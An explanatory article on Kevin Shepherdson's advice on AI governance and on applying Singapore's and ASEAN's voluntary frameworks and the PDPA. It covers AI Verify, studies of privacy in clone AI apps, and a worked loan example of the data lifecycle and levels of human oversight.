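# Kevin Shepherdson on Putting Singapore and ASEAN AI Governance Frameworks into Practice

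## Kevin Shepherdson and the Singapore and ASEAN frameworks

Kevin Shepherdson is the founder and chief executive of Straits Interactive, a Singapore company that sells training, advice and software for data protection and, more recently, for AI. He writes and speaks about how companies should govern the AI they use, often for data protection officers (the people responsible for an organisation's compliance with data protection law) and small firms without technical staff.

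Most official guidance on AI governance in Southeast Asia is voluntary, including Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (2019), its testing kit AI Verify (2022), and the guide that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published in 2024. Companies must, however, comply with Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), which governs how organisations collect, use and disclose personal data, with or without AI. Shepherdson came to AI through his work on the PDPA. He appears to have said little in public about AI Verify or the ASEAN Guide by name, so readers should not treat his advice as commentary on them.

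### From do-not-call lists to AI

Shepherdson studied English language, politics and information studies, according to FutureCIO's *Kevin Shepherdson*, and worked his way up at Creative Technology, a Singapore audio company. He moved to Sun Microsystems in 2001, where he became a marketing director, and later held senior marketing posts at Oracle.

In The Manila Times' *Shaping data privacy* (2023), Shepherdson recalls that the managing director of a real estate company wanted help in 2013 with Singapore's coming Do-Not-Call Registry, which covers telemarketing. This led him and Alvin Toh, a former colleague from Sun, to start Straits Interactive to make that kind of compliance simple. By his account, their first product, Spider Gate, earned a million dollars in its first year, when he had hoped for a few hundred dollars a month. The account comes from a newspaper profile summarised by DPEX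 Network, the company's own community site. The company later added privacy management software, courses for data protection officers and PDPA consultancy.

He also wrote *99 Privacy Breaches to Beware Of* with William Hioe and Lyn Boxall. Women's Forum's *Kevin Shepherdson* (2024) describes him as an official Asia-Pacific trainer for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which certifies people in the field. According to Straits Interactive (2025), in November 2025 he was a Doctor of Business Administration candidate at Golden Gate University in San Francisco, specialising in generative AI. He says his doctoral research is on AI governance.

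That description comes from an interview, New in Asia's *Kevin Shepherdson Leads the Charge on AI, Data, & Digital Talent*, in which he also said he had trained or influenced "over 10,000" professionals in Singapore alone, counting workshops, consulting and public speaking. His publisher's biography, Marshall Cavendish's *Kevin Shepherdson*, gives the same number for people he has trained, which should be a smaller group, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

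Straits Interactive has a product for most of the steps he recommends. Digital for Life's *Straits Interactive* lists software, advisory services, more than 40 courses and Capabara, a platform that lets staff who cannot program build generative AI tools. According to Singapore Management University (2024), the company is an authorised trainer for the IAPP's AI governance certificate, a three-day course that it offers with the university's training arm. Singapore Management University (2025) reported that the two joined a small-business association in November 2025 to promote generative AI among small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Capabara provided the technology for the programme, which included a guide that Shepherdson co-wrote.

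In his year-end article *2025*, Shepherdson (2025) wrote that the company chose to "evangelise the value of Generative AI" first and advocate managing the risks afterwards. He also called data protection and data governance "the foundation" and presented Capabara and the company's courses as the way to build on it. *Reasoning, Frugality, and the Future of AI* (DPEX Network, 2026), a company report of a talk he gave that year, cites a performance gain of about 14% from the company's own reasoning method, on internal benchmarks, and ends with a sales address. Shepherdson's advice may still be sound, but his firm sells both the skills training and the well-governed tools that he tells companies they lack.

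### What binds a company and what does not

Singapore has no general AI law. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Singapore chapter comes from the law firm Drew & Napier, reports no immediate plans for one. Parliament has legislated on particular uses. For example, it has banned election advertising that shows realistic fakes of candidates, and makers must register medical devices that contain machine learning. Ordinary contract and negligence law applies when an AI system causes harm.

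The PDPA also applies to personal data that private companies use to train an AI system and to personal data that the system processes once it is running. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces the act, is part of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), so the same organisation enforces the binding law and writes much of Singapore's voluntary AI guidance. In March 2024, the PDPC issued advisory guidelines on the use of personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions.

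Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, call the voluntary material "quasi" regulation, meaning that government influences how businesses behave without making formal rules. They add that Singapore can legislate quickly if it sees a need, which gives companies some reason to take the guidance seriously.

PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) connects the two layers. Adopting the framework does not exempt a company from any law, but PDPC says that doing so will help the company demonstrate the kind of accountable data practices the PDPA calls for. Some of the same records can therefore be used for both. For example, recording where a model's training data came from is good AI governance, and the record is also useful if PDPC asks about that data.

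### The Model Framework

PDPC released the first edition of the Model Framework in January 2019 and the second in January 2020. The second edition remains Singapore's general guidance for traditional AI, which predicts or classifies and does not produce new content. It is for organisations in any sector that deploy AI at scale, and it expressly excludes those that only install an updated off-the-shelf package that now contains AI. This is a significant gap for small firms, which probably get much of their AI this way.

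The framework has two guiding principles. The first is that an organisation should be able to explain the decisions it makes with AI, be open about how it makes them, and treat people fairly. The second is human-centricity, which means that whoever designs or uses an AI system should make people's well-being and safety a main concern. PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are unattainable and asks organisations to come as close as they can.

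These principles translate into tasks in four areas of practice. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that works on data policy, summarises the measures in each area in its explainer *AI Verify*. Under internal governance, for example, a lender that wants a model to sort loan applications would decide who is responsible for the model, train the staff who will work with it, and set up reports to management and periodic reviews.

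The next area is human involvement in decisions. The lender estimates how likely a wrong decision is to harm an applicant, and how severe and reversible that harm would be. It uses this assessment to choose one of three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person makes the final decision. With a human over the loop, the system runs while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system decides alone. PDPC contrasts a medical diagnosis with a product recommendation, where an error matters far less.

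Operations management covers the data and the model. The lender traces where its data came from, checks that they are accurate and complete, and keeps separate datasets for training, validation and testing. It may run a counterfactual test, changing one attribute of an applicant, such as sex, to see whether the decision changes. In the last area, communication with stakeholders, the lender tells applicants in simple language that it uses AI and gives them a way to ask for a review.

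PDPC published a self-assessment guide and a collection of company examples to go with the framework. It also advises organisations to consider a solution without AI where the cost of deploying AI ethically exceeds the expected benefit.

### AI Verify

AI Verify gives a company a way to document measures like these and to test some of them. IMDA and PDPC launched it as a pilot in May 2022, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA owns, has made it available as open-source software. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has eleven principles:

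- transparency, explainability and reproducibility;
- safety, security and robustness;
- fairness and data governance;
- accountability, and human agency and oversight;
- inclusive growth, with societal and environmental well-being.

These principles have 106 checks under them, including 17 for safety, 15 for transparency and four for data governance. Privacy has no separate heading, so a company that handles personal data cannot substitute AI Verify for its work on the PDPA.

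Most of the work consists of process checks. Each principle has desired outcomes, each outcome has processes that should achieve it, and each process requires evidence. For transparency, one process is to write a policy on what the company tells consumers about its AI, and the evidence is the policy document.

Technical tests are separate and narrower in scope. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the toolkit tests traditional AI for fairness, explainability and robustness. A second tool, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on large language models. It uses sets of benchmark questions and red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

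The owner or developer of a system can run all this alone, inside its own computer systems, so neither the data nor the model has to leave the company. Outside auditors can use the same material. The company gets a summary report. The Future of Privacy Forum explained in 2023 that, for the process checks, the report records whether the required documents exist.

Such a report is evidence for a company's claims about its own system, but it certifies little. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias. The pilot version also had no thresholds, so a fairness score had no pass mark. A company can also have a written policy that its staff ignore. A customer who hears that a supplier has "done AI Verify" should ask to see the report and find out who carried out the tests.

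Two related schemes do involve certification or accreditation. Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The foundation has mapped AI Verify to that standard, so work on one should partly carry over to the other. EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, reported in May 2026 that the foundation would also launch an AI Tester Accreditation Programme by the third quarter of the year. The programme accredits testing firms, not AI systems, for twelve months. It covers only technical testing, not audits of a company's governance.

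### The ASEAN Guide

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics covers the same four areas as Singapore's Model Framework, under identical headings, and lists the Model Framework among existing frameworks. Allen and colleagues also see Singapore's influence in the guide.

The principles are more numerous, seven in place of two:

- Transparency and explainability: people should know when a system uses AI and be able to understand the reasons for its decisions.
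- Fairness and equity: deployers should test regularly for bias and correct what they find.
- Security and safety: developers and deployers should assess risks, reduce them to an acceptable level and protect systems against attack.
- Human-centricity: AI should benefit people and not harm them.
- Privacy and data governance: organisations should protect personal data and manage data properly from collection to disposal.
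- Accountability and integrity: people remain answerable for what a system does.
- Robustness and reliability: a system should cope with errors and unexpected input, and give consistent results.

Annex A may be the part a company can use most immediately. It is a template of about a dozen pages for assessing the risk and impact of an AI system, and it helps a company decide how closely people should watch the system, since that depends on how risky it is. ASEAN recommends assessing risk before any data collection or modelling begins. Six case studies follow the template, including those on the ride-hailing company Gojek and Singapore's Ministry of Education.

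The ASEAN Guide covers the design, development and deployment of AI, and it includes recommendations to governments, such as setting up a regional working group. It is limited to traditional AI in commercial and other non-military uses. It is voluntary and does not replace national laws. A company that operates in several ASEAN countries can use one template for all of them, but it still has to check each country's law.

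### Later versions

Both Singapore and ASEAN wrote their first documents for traditional AI. They have since added to them, and all the additions are voluntary as well:

- May 2024: Singapore completed its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which sets out nine dimensions of trustworthy generative AI and actions for industry and policymakers.
- January 2025: ASEAN issued an expanded guide on generative AI.
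- May 2025: The AI Verify Foundation extended its testing framework to generative AI.
- January 2026: IMDA issued its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI.
- May 2026: IMDA published version 1.5 of the agentic framework, with a further update on 5 June.

ASEAN wrote its expanded guide for policymakers, so companies will find fewer instructions in it than the title suggests. It covers six risks identified in the 2024 guide, including disinformation, deepfakes and loss of confidentiality, and recommends government action in nine areas, such as incident reporting and testing. The 2024 guide still applies alongside it.

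IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) addresses companies directly. Agentic AI can plan and act over several steps, for instance by updating a customer database or making a payment, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has read the output. Like the 2020 framework, this one has four areas, but they are different. A company should assess and limit the risks beforehand, partly by restricting what an agent can access. It should also make named people accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip users to do their part.

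The greatest change concerns human involvement. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale, and recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. Approval can become a formality because people tend to trust a system that is usually right, and a reviewer who approves everything within seconds is probably not checking anything. Version 1.5, which draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, therefore adds that organisations should monitor how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond.

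## Checking AI tools before a company adopts them

Most of this guidance is for companies that design or deploy their own AI systems. Shepherdson's April 2023 articles on generative AI cover the more modest decision that a small firm usually faces, such as whether staff may upload a client's spreadsheet to an app someone else built.

### Core, clone and combination apps

In *Navigating the clone wars in generative AI*, Shepherdson (2023) sorted the many apps then entering the market into categories. Core apps come from the companies that develop the models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT. Clone apps come from other companies, often start-ups or lone developers, that use someone else's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Combination apps are existing products, such as those of Adobe and Microsoft, with generative AI added by their makers.

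Shepherdson uses "clone" loosely, to cover both products in their own right, such as Jasper and Copy.ai, and the more than 100 apps on Google Play that used ChatGPT's API and had "ChatGPT" in their names. The two groups probably don't carry the same risk.

Shepherdson's main worry about clone apps is that they give another company access to the user's data. When an employee uploads a business plan to a clone, its developer receives the document, sends it to the model provider, and passes the answer back. The developer may also keep a copy. With a core app, the employer has one fewer company to check. He adds that some clone developers had little experience with AI and might not prioritise privacy and security. He also says venture funding was driving a race to make money, often from personalised advertising.

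He asks firms to read the provider's privacy policy and terms of use before they share any corporate data, and to look for the following:

- **Data use:** what the provider collects, whether the service needs it, and whether the provider collects whole conversations or only the user's inputs.
- **Retention:** how long the provider stores the data and when it deletes them.
- **Sharing:** whether third parties receive the data, and under what conditions.
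- **Security:** how the provider protects data in storage and in transmission.
- **User rights:** whether the customer can see, correct or delete its data.

Four days later, Shepherdson (2023) warned in *AI clone wars* that users of quite a few apps granted the provider and its partners a worldwide, royalty-free right to modify, publish and distribute whatever they submitted. A firm that uploads a client's documents on those terms may be giving away rights it does not own. He also told firms to check the provider's security record and AI expertise, and whether it employs a privacy officer or security team. He advised them to share as little data as possible and to write a policy on generative AI for their own staff.

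These are sensible checks, and a firm without a lawyer can do most of them in an afternoon. But they depend heavily on what the provider chooses to publish. Shepherdson saw this problem with app store privacy labels, which developers fill in themselves. He wrote that many developers claimed their apps collected no personal data, yet his team was "bombarded with personalised ads" soon after it started using them. The ads suggest the labels were wrong but don't prove it, since an advertising network may already have had data about the users. He advises reading the privacy policy rather than trusting the label, but the developer is responsible for both.

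### The two studies of 2023

Straits Interactive's research arm, the Data Protection Excellence Centre, then tried to measure the problem by examining 113 popular desktop apps between May and July 2023. It selected the apps from recommendations, reviews and advertisements. About 48% came from North America and 20% from the European Union, according to Daily Guardian's *New research reveals majority of AI applications fall short of GDPR*, which printed the company's findings.

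| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Privacy policy | 12% of apps had not published one |
| Legal basis for using personal data | 69% of apps with a policy named one |
| Retention | 35% did not say how long they kept data |
| AI model | 64% were unclear about which model they used; fewer than 10% were open about their use of AI or the source of their models |
| Decisions about users | One app explained whether AI influenced them |
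| Children | Half of the apps meant for children considered age limits and met child privacy standards |
| Income | 56% used subscriptions; 31% leaned towards advertising |

The team sorted the apps into core, clone and combination, but the company reported totals only for the whole sample, so a firm cannot learn from the results whether clones did worse than core apps. The closest evidence is that start-ups and individual developers made most of the apps that had no privacy policy. The results also fit poorly with Shepherdson's point about advertising, because subscriptions were almost twice as common as advertising, though the mobile apps he had in mind may be different.

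The headline's claim about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is stronger than the numbers support. The researchers thought the GDPR applied to 32% of the apps and that 48% of those complied. If the 32% is a share of all 113 apps, the law applied to about 36 of them and about 19 did not comply, which is about a sixth of the sample. The headline's other claim, about AI transparency, has better support.

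The finding that 63% of apps cited the GDPR also needs careful interpretation. Lyn Boxall, a lawyer on the research team who had co-written Shepherdson's earlier book, suspected that many developers had used automatic policy generators without understanding when the law applies. She may well be right, but a developer can also choose to offer GDPR-style rights to everyone. Burroughes (2023), in *Study Shows That Generative AI Apps Fall Short On Privacy Standards*, repeated the figures and the general conclusion for readers in wealth management.

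For the second study, the team searched Google Play for "ChatGPT" and selected 100 clone apps with a combined 44 million downloads. It compared what each developer declared in the store's Data Safety section with the permissions the app requested on the phone. WealthBriefingAsia's *Singapore-Based Study Flags AI-Linked Privacy Worries* (2023) covered the study on 1 September.

Newsbytes.PH's *Makati law firm impressed by new AI-powered software from SG* gives the fullest account. Of the 100 apps, 46 declared that they collected no personal data, but 29 of those requested a permission that would let them collect it. Across the whole sample, 72% requested such a permission, 41% requested microphone access, and 36% requested permission to change or delete photos and files. The developers of 42% of the apps said that users could not have their data deleted. Being popular did not make an app safe,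 as five of the apps were among the top 30 free productivity apps.

If both counts cover the same permissions, 63% of the apps labelled as collecting no personal data requested a relevant permission, compared with 80% of the rest. By this rough test, the labels were only a weak guide to whether an app requested such a permission.

Straits Interactive described this as a gap between declared practices and "actual behavior", but the team did not measure what data left the phones. A permission shows only what an app could do, and a developer may want the microphone so that users can dictate. A better argument is that whatever a user types has to reach OpenAI for the app to work, so a promise that the app collects nothing personal is hard to believe regardless of its permissions.

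The team also counted it as a contradiction when an app declared no sharing with third parties but used OpenAI's API, as 68% of the apps did. Later research suggests a more innocent explanation for some of these cases. In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) compared the Data Safety labels of 6,051 Android apps with their privacy policies, using a language model to extract the policies' contents. They found at least one mismatch in over 90% of the apps. Most of the mismatches were omissions from the label. The researchers suspect a "service-provider loophole", in which developers mention transfers to their suppliers in the policy but not on the label. An app that sends prompts to OpenAI for processing could easily fit that description.

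A few months before Shepherdson's team began its study of clones, Mozilla (2023) found discrepancies between label and policy in nearly 80% of the apps it reviewed, including TikTok and Twitter, so clones look less exceptional. Clone developers may have been worse than others, but a study that looked only at clones can't show whether they were.

Neither of the company's samples was random, so the percentages describe only the apps the team picked. Straits Interactive also had products to promote. Its announcement of the desktop study ended by promoting a new course, and Newsbytes.PH reported the mobile study in an article about the Philippine launch of Capabara, the company's AI platform. This is a reason to be wary of the more alarming descriptions, but it does not make the counts wrong, since anyone could have checked many of them on the apps' own pages. Both studies are also old as evidence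 about today's apps. Shepherdson was still using them in July 2024, when he wrote the article that became *The Importance of Diligence for Businesses in Utilising Generative AI Applications* (2024).

### What later evidence adds

A security failure in early 2026 gave the best support for Shepherdson's worry that the company behind a clone, which sits between users and the model, could be the weak point. An independent researcher found that he could read the stored chats of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) put the exposure at 300 million messages from over 25 million users. According to 404 Media, the app's developer had misconfigured Google Firebase, where it stored the data, so outsiders could easily pass as authenticated users.

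Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that the same researcher scanned 200 iOS apps and found the flaw in 103 of them. He told the developer on 20 January, and it reportedly fixed the error within hours. A customer could not have learned about the flaw from the privacy policy, even by reading it carefully. Of Shepherdson's checks, sharing as little information as possible would have helped most.

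Core apps need checking as well. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five providers trained their models on consumers' chats by default, and all reserved the right to have people read them. With at least two, a user who had opted out of training could undo that choice for a whole conversation by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Another provider stored chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user agreed to training, unless the user deleted them.

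Christakis worked from public documents and did not audit what the companies actually do, a limit his study shares with the 113-app study. He also left out third-party apps, so he cannot say whether clones are worse. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, his summary for the IAPP, he explains that he excluded business plans because they typically come with stronger contractual and technical protections. For a firm, the type of plan may matter more than whether an app is core or a clone. ChatGPT on an employee's free account and ChatGPT under a business contract are both core apps in Shepherdson's scheme, but the provider may treat the data quite differently.

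Official advice in Singapore now overlaps with much of what Shepherdson wrote in 2023. *Safe & Secure Use of Generative AI for Individuals*, a joint advisory issued by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and IMDA on 28 July 2026, recommends reputable tools with clear privacy policies and warns particularly about unofficial mobile apps and browser extensions. It advises users to be suspicious of unknown developers and of permissions that do not fit an app's purpose, such as access to the camera or location. It also tells people never to give workplace information to generative AI tools without authorisation.

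The advisory is stricter than Shepherdson on one point. It says that, unless the terms show otherwise, users should assume the provider can see everything they enter and may train models on it. Although the advisory is for individuals, the law firm Baker McKenzie suggested in August that employers check whether their own policies and training cover the same risks.

The authorities are also trying to make such checks easier. IMDA and PDPC launched transparency guidelines for chatbots on 20 July 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA and PDPC publish guides relating to generative AI* (2026). GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?* reported that the guidelines include a short information card that covers data protection and that IMDA compares to a nutrition label. Shepherdson's warning about labels that developers fill in themselves would also apply to these cards unless somebody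 verifies them.

### The AI Factory

By November 2025, Shepherdson was more concerned with getting ordinary staff to build apps than with choosing them. *The AI Factory*, which he wrote with Celine Chew and Jay Gonzalez, is a guide for SMEs to doing this without writing code. Chew is head of learning and development at Straits Interactive, and Gonzalez is a vice provost at Golden Gate University, where Shepherdson and Chew were doctoral candidates. The university and a partner, Eduvate Hub, sponsored the book, according to Straits Interactive (2025).

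In the title's metaphor, data, knowledge and prompts are the raw materials, AI models are the machines, and employees are the workers who guide the machines. The products are texts, insights or automated actions, and evaluation and governance are the quality control.

Shepherdson (2025), in an article also called *The AI Factory*, describes three layers of maturity. "AI fluency" means using AI effectively and knowing its risks and limits. "AI literacy in practice" means creating and deploying small apps for real business problems. "AI capability" means designing and managing whole workflows that include AI, with attention to reliability and governance. For example, a personnel officer might first learn that a chatbot can invent a leave entitlement, then build an assistant that answers from the staff handbook, and eventually make it part of the department's work, with someone assigned to check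 its answers.

Staff need knowledge of how generative AI works, practical skills such as writing prompts, suitable tools, defined processes, and what Shepherdson calls a "transformation mindset", meaning a willingness to experiment and redesign work. He advises most firms to start with an "AI workshop", in which a team chooses a use for AI that serves a business goal, selects a model and platform, and arranges for people to review the output. The team then measures the results and tries again.

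He often says that this is for the 80% who are not technical, but he defines that 80% differently in different places. In that article, it is the share of people building AI applications who have no technical background. In his December article, it is the non-technical share of the whole workforce, and on the book's preview page, it is the share of professionals who only consume AI. He gives no source for any of these claims, so the number is better read as a slogan.

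Under the model, staff should learn about data handling, choose tools with data protection in mind, and set rules for data use, and firms should anticipate risks such as data leakage. But none of the workshop steps is a data protection check, which is surprising because Shepherdson had spent 2023 telling firms what to ask before they uploaded anything. A firm that follows the guide should ask those questions after selecting a platform and before giving it any documents.

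The omission matters because the staff are building something close to what Shepherdson himself defines as a clone app. When a personnel officer builds an assistant on another company's model and fills it with internal documents, the firm takes the role of the inexperienced developer. The platform supplier, whether Capabara or any other, is also one more company that handles the data.

Shepherdson argues that suppliers should build safeguards into their AI tools. In his December 2025 article, he called data protection and data governance foundations that "remain non-negotiable" and explained why his company had promoted AI's benefits before its risks. He wrote that AI without governance "scales risk", while AI without capability "stalls transformation". His company had therefore developed one tool that lets non-technical staff create AI apps and another that helps them apply responsible AI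 practices to those apps.

There is a reasonable case for this. Employees without an approved tool may well use a clone app on their own phones, so delaying adoption does not necessarily avoid the risk. Still, if the foundations are non-negotiable, they should come first in the instructions as well.

Data protection has a more definite place in the training programme around the book. The Association of Small and Medium Enterprises, one of the partners, wants to build on rapid growth in AI adoption. Its president said that adoption among Singapore's SMEs had risen from 4.2% to 14.5% in a year, as Singapore Management University reported at the launch. Singapore Management University (2026) then announced a graduate diploma, due to start in May 2026, that uses the book as a core text. Learners must complete two certificates, one of which covers generative AI, ethics and data protection. Shepherdson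 said that he wanted learners to become "builders and governors" of AI. However, they can choose 16 workshops or networking sessions instead of the project, in which they would build a tool for a real business problem.

The guide does not appear to give firms steps for using any official framework. Shepherdson names none in his article about it, although in 2024 he told businesses to follow PDPC's guidelines on personal data in AI systems. *Governing the Shift from Tools to Digital Teammates with the AI Factory* (Toh, 2026) draws on the book for a seven-part checklist that includes an agent's purpose, its permissions and the person who supervises it. Toh, the company's co-founder, mentions the GDPR and the EU's AI Act as examples of legal limits, but nothing from Singapore or ASEAN.

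A firm that wants to combine the guide with the Model Framework therefore has to match the two itself. Some of this is easy, since both call for clear responsibility and human review. But the workshop steps include human review for every tool, while under the Model Framework the amount of review depends on the risk of harm.

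## Extending data protection into AI governance

Six months before *The AI Factory*, Shepherdson gave data protection a much larger part in AI governance. In *Why DPOs Must Evolve Beyond Traditional Data Lifecycles*, Shepherdson and Wang (2025) argue that data protection officers should oversee how their organisations use AI, and that the usual way of thinking about personal data does not prepare them for it. Sarah Wang Han, his co-author, is head of legal research at Straits Interactive. The article ends by promoting two of the company's courses, but it also explains in some detail how a privacy programme could grow into an AI one.

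### Two lifecycles

A data lifecycle is the series of stages that data pass through in an organisation. Shepherdson and Wang first sort the obligations in the PDPA into a "traditional" lifecycle:

- **Collection:** the organisation tells people why it wants their data, obtains consent and takes no more than it needs.
- **Use:** it keeps to the stated purpose and makes sure the data are accurate.
- **Disclosure:** it limits transfers to other parties and countries, and reports breaches.
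- **Storage and disposal:** it secures the data, lets people see and correct them, and deletes them when it no longer needs them.

Accountability is their fifth phase, although it applies throughout. It covers appointing a data protection officer, writing policies and training staff.

They call this lifecycle "linear and reactive", by which they seem to mean that it follows data in one direction and serves mainly to prevent breaches of the law. They argue that generative AI produces new content unpredictably, learns from sources the organisation does not control, and can affect people through false or unfair output. Checking consent forms, for example, will not show an officer that a chatbot has invented an accusation against a customer.

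Their alternative comes from ISO/IEC 38505-1, an international standard on the governance of data. It has six stages, which correspond roughly to the PDPA phases as follows:

| Stage | What the organisation does | Nearest PDPA phase |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Acquires or creates data | Collection |
| Store | Keeps data securely | Storage and disposal |
| Report | Analyses data or trains a model on them | Use |
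| Decide | Acts on the result, through a person or a system | Use |
| Distribute | Shares data or AI output | Disclosure |
| Dispose | Archives, anonymises or deletes data and old models | Storage and disposal |

Shepherdson and Wang's argument depends on "report" and "decide", which they present as additional stages. They write that the real risk with AI lies in how organisations interpret data and act on them. This somewhat overstates the gap in the law, since their own "use" phase includes profiling and PDPC's 2024 guidelines specifically cover AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. Toh writes in *AI Governance Takes off* that the guidelines are not binding, but that PDPC will probably enforce the PDPA in line with them.

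Still, splitting "use" into "report" and "decide" is worthwhile because each raises different questions. Under the PDPA, an officer asks whether the company may use the data for this purpose and whether the data are accurate. At "report", the officer must also ask whether the analysis supports its conclusion. At "decide", the officer asks whether acting on that conclusion is fair and whether anyone can explain or reverse the decision.

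The examples in Shepherdson and Wang's article give little support to their claim that privacy risks now arise beyond collection and storage. Samsung employees pasted proprietary code into ChatGPT, Zoom had ambiguous consent terms for AI training, and Clearview AI collected biometric data without consent. All three cases concern collection, consent or disclosure, which the traditional data lifecycle already covers, and Samsung's code was not personal data. A biased hiring model would have been a better example.

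The new lifecycle also adds to the data protection officer's work. Shepherdson and Wang want officers to push for a data governance committee, advise on AI ethics, and check that AI applications are fair and explainable. They also want officers to help the business get value from its data and to be "business enablers", not "show-stoppers". These roles can conflict, because an officer judged by how many AI projects go ahead will find it harder to stop a bad one.

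### A loan application in six stages

Shepherdson and Wang mention loan scoring as an example of "decide" but do not follow it through the lifecycle. The lender example below uses invented details to illustrate what the PDPA requires at each stage and what Singapore's Model Framework adds.

**Collect.** The lender asks applicants for their income, debts and employment history. Under the PDPA, it must explain why it wants the data, obtain consent unless an exception applies, and collect only what is reasonable for that purpose. Under the Model Framework, it should also check whether the data represent the people the model will assess. If the lender rarely approved self-employed applicants in the past, it has few records of how they repay, and a model trained on those records may predict their repayment poorly. PDPC calls this selection bias, and it can occur even if every record is correct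 and lawfully obtained.

**Store.** The lender must protect the data and let applicants see and correct them. The Model Framework calls for a record of data sources, which staff can use to trace a disputed debt figure to its origin. Shepherdson and Wang would extend storage controls to model parameters and logs of what users type into a chatbot.

A lender trains a model on past loans and uses it to score new applicants. Toh explains that a company may use personal data to develop an AI system with meaningful consent or under exceptions such as the one for business improvement. Under the Model Framework, the lender also compares the model's results across demographic groups, records why it chose this model over others, and puts one department in charge of deciding which model to deploy.

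A lender refuses a loan because the applicant scored below the cut-off. Section 23 of the PDPA requires the lender to make a reasonable effort to ensure that personal data it is likely to use in a decision about the applicant are accurate and complete. That protects the applicant from a wrong debt figure, but not from a bad model. Under the Model Framework, the lender would also offer a human review and an explanation. In PDPC's example, the explanation is that the loan would have been approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower.

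**Distribute.** When the lender sends the result to a partner company, it needs a lawful basis to disclose the data and, if the partner is abroad, must meet the PDPA's transfer rules. PDPC suggests also telling applicants that a poor credit rating may lead other lenders to refuse them, and that they can reverse the decision by providing more evidence of their creditworthiness.

**Dispose.** Once the lender has no legal or business need for the data, it must stop keeping them in a form that identifies the applicant. In the Model Framework, however, PDPC recommends keeping an audit trail of decisions for as long as is appropriate in the industry. Shepherdson and Wang list both over-retention and the inability to audit old AI behaviour as risks, but do not say how to balance them. The lender could delete most of the file and keep the score, the model version and the main reasons until the period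 for complaints has passed.

They also refer to a "right to be forgotten" at this stage and a "right to explanation" at "decide". Neither is among the PDPA obligations in their table, and both terms are more familiar from debates about European law, so a Singapore company should not assume that the PDPA contains them.

In practice, the stages also form a loop. The lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the model's decisions determine what data the next version can be trained on. PDPC warns that retraining on data that have already passed through a model can reinforce a bias. The six-stage lifecycle, like the one it replaces, is linear unless somebody adds this loop.

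### Setting the level of human involvement

Shepherdson and Wang list "human-in-the-loop" as a priority at "decide" without saying when a company could use less human oversight. The Model Framework has a method for this, a grid that rates both the probability and the severity of harm as high or low. The company uses the result to choose among three arrangements, from a human in the loop to a human out of the loop. ASEAN's guide adopts the same three arrangements.

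PDPC works through only one easy case, an online shop that recommends food products. A poor recommendation does little harm, because the customer still chooses what to buy, so the shop can let the system run on its own. PDPC does not prescribe an arrangement for each of the other combinations. Companies must define harm for their own sector and consider whether human involvement is feasible.

Companies have reached different conclusions about how much to involve people in AI decisions. Grab, the ride-hailing company, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute and lets the system decide alone, partly because a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone. Suade Labs, whose software helps banks with regulatory reporting, requires a person to decide because mistakes are costly and interpreting the results takes expertise. DBS Bank chose human supervision for its anti-money-laundering model after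 using the grid, according to Computer Weekly.

A wrongly refused home loan could do serious harm, so a member of the lender's staff should make the final decision even if errors are rare. That person needs to see which factors the model used and how much weight each had. For a small instalment purchase, the lender might let the model decide under supervision and offer a review on request.

A lender that enters only the average probability in the grid can also miss a much higher error rate for one group. Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people apply and the model wrongly refuses 200 of them, or 2%. If 1,000 of the applicants are self-employed and 110 of the wrong refusals are theirs, the rate is 11% for them and 1% for everyone else.

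### Does data protection come first?

There is a good practical case for starting with data protection. A company that complies with the PDPA already has someone responsible for personal data, some record of what it holds, and procedures for complaints and breaches. It can add questions about AI to an existing impact assessment much more easily than it can set up a new department. However, Shepherdson and Wang write that traditional compliance remains essential but is "no longer sufficient".

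Shepherdson had heard a version of this argument in November 2021, when he moderated a webinar with four speakers. *Governing AI & Privacy in ASEAN* (2021), published by his company's DPEX Network, summarises the discussion. David Bodoff, an AI expert at the University of Haifa, said that AI ethics and older data ethics overlap a great deal, but that some uses of AI could comply with privacy rules and still "feel wrong". Lyn Boxall, the privacy lawyer, put more weight on people knowing which of their data a company uses and how. The summary does not record Shepherdson's own view.

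The loan example shows how much these positions can differ. Suppose the lender finds that people who apply after midnight repay less often, and lowers their scores. It tells applicants, obtains their consent and records the time correctly. This largely meets Boxall's concern about disclosure, but many people would still object that the hour has little to do with their reliability as borrowers and that using it may penalise shift workers. Bodoff's phrase identifies the problem, but a company cannot apply a feeling consistently as a test. It needs a more definite rule, such as requiring that each factor have a plausible connection to repayment and not put a particular group at a serious disadvantage.

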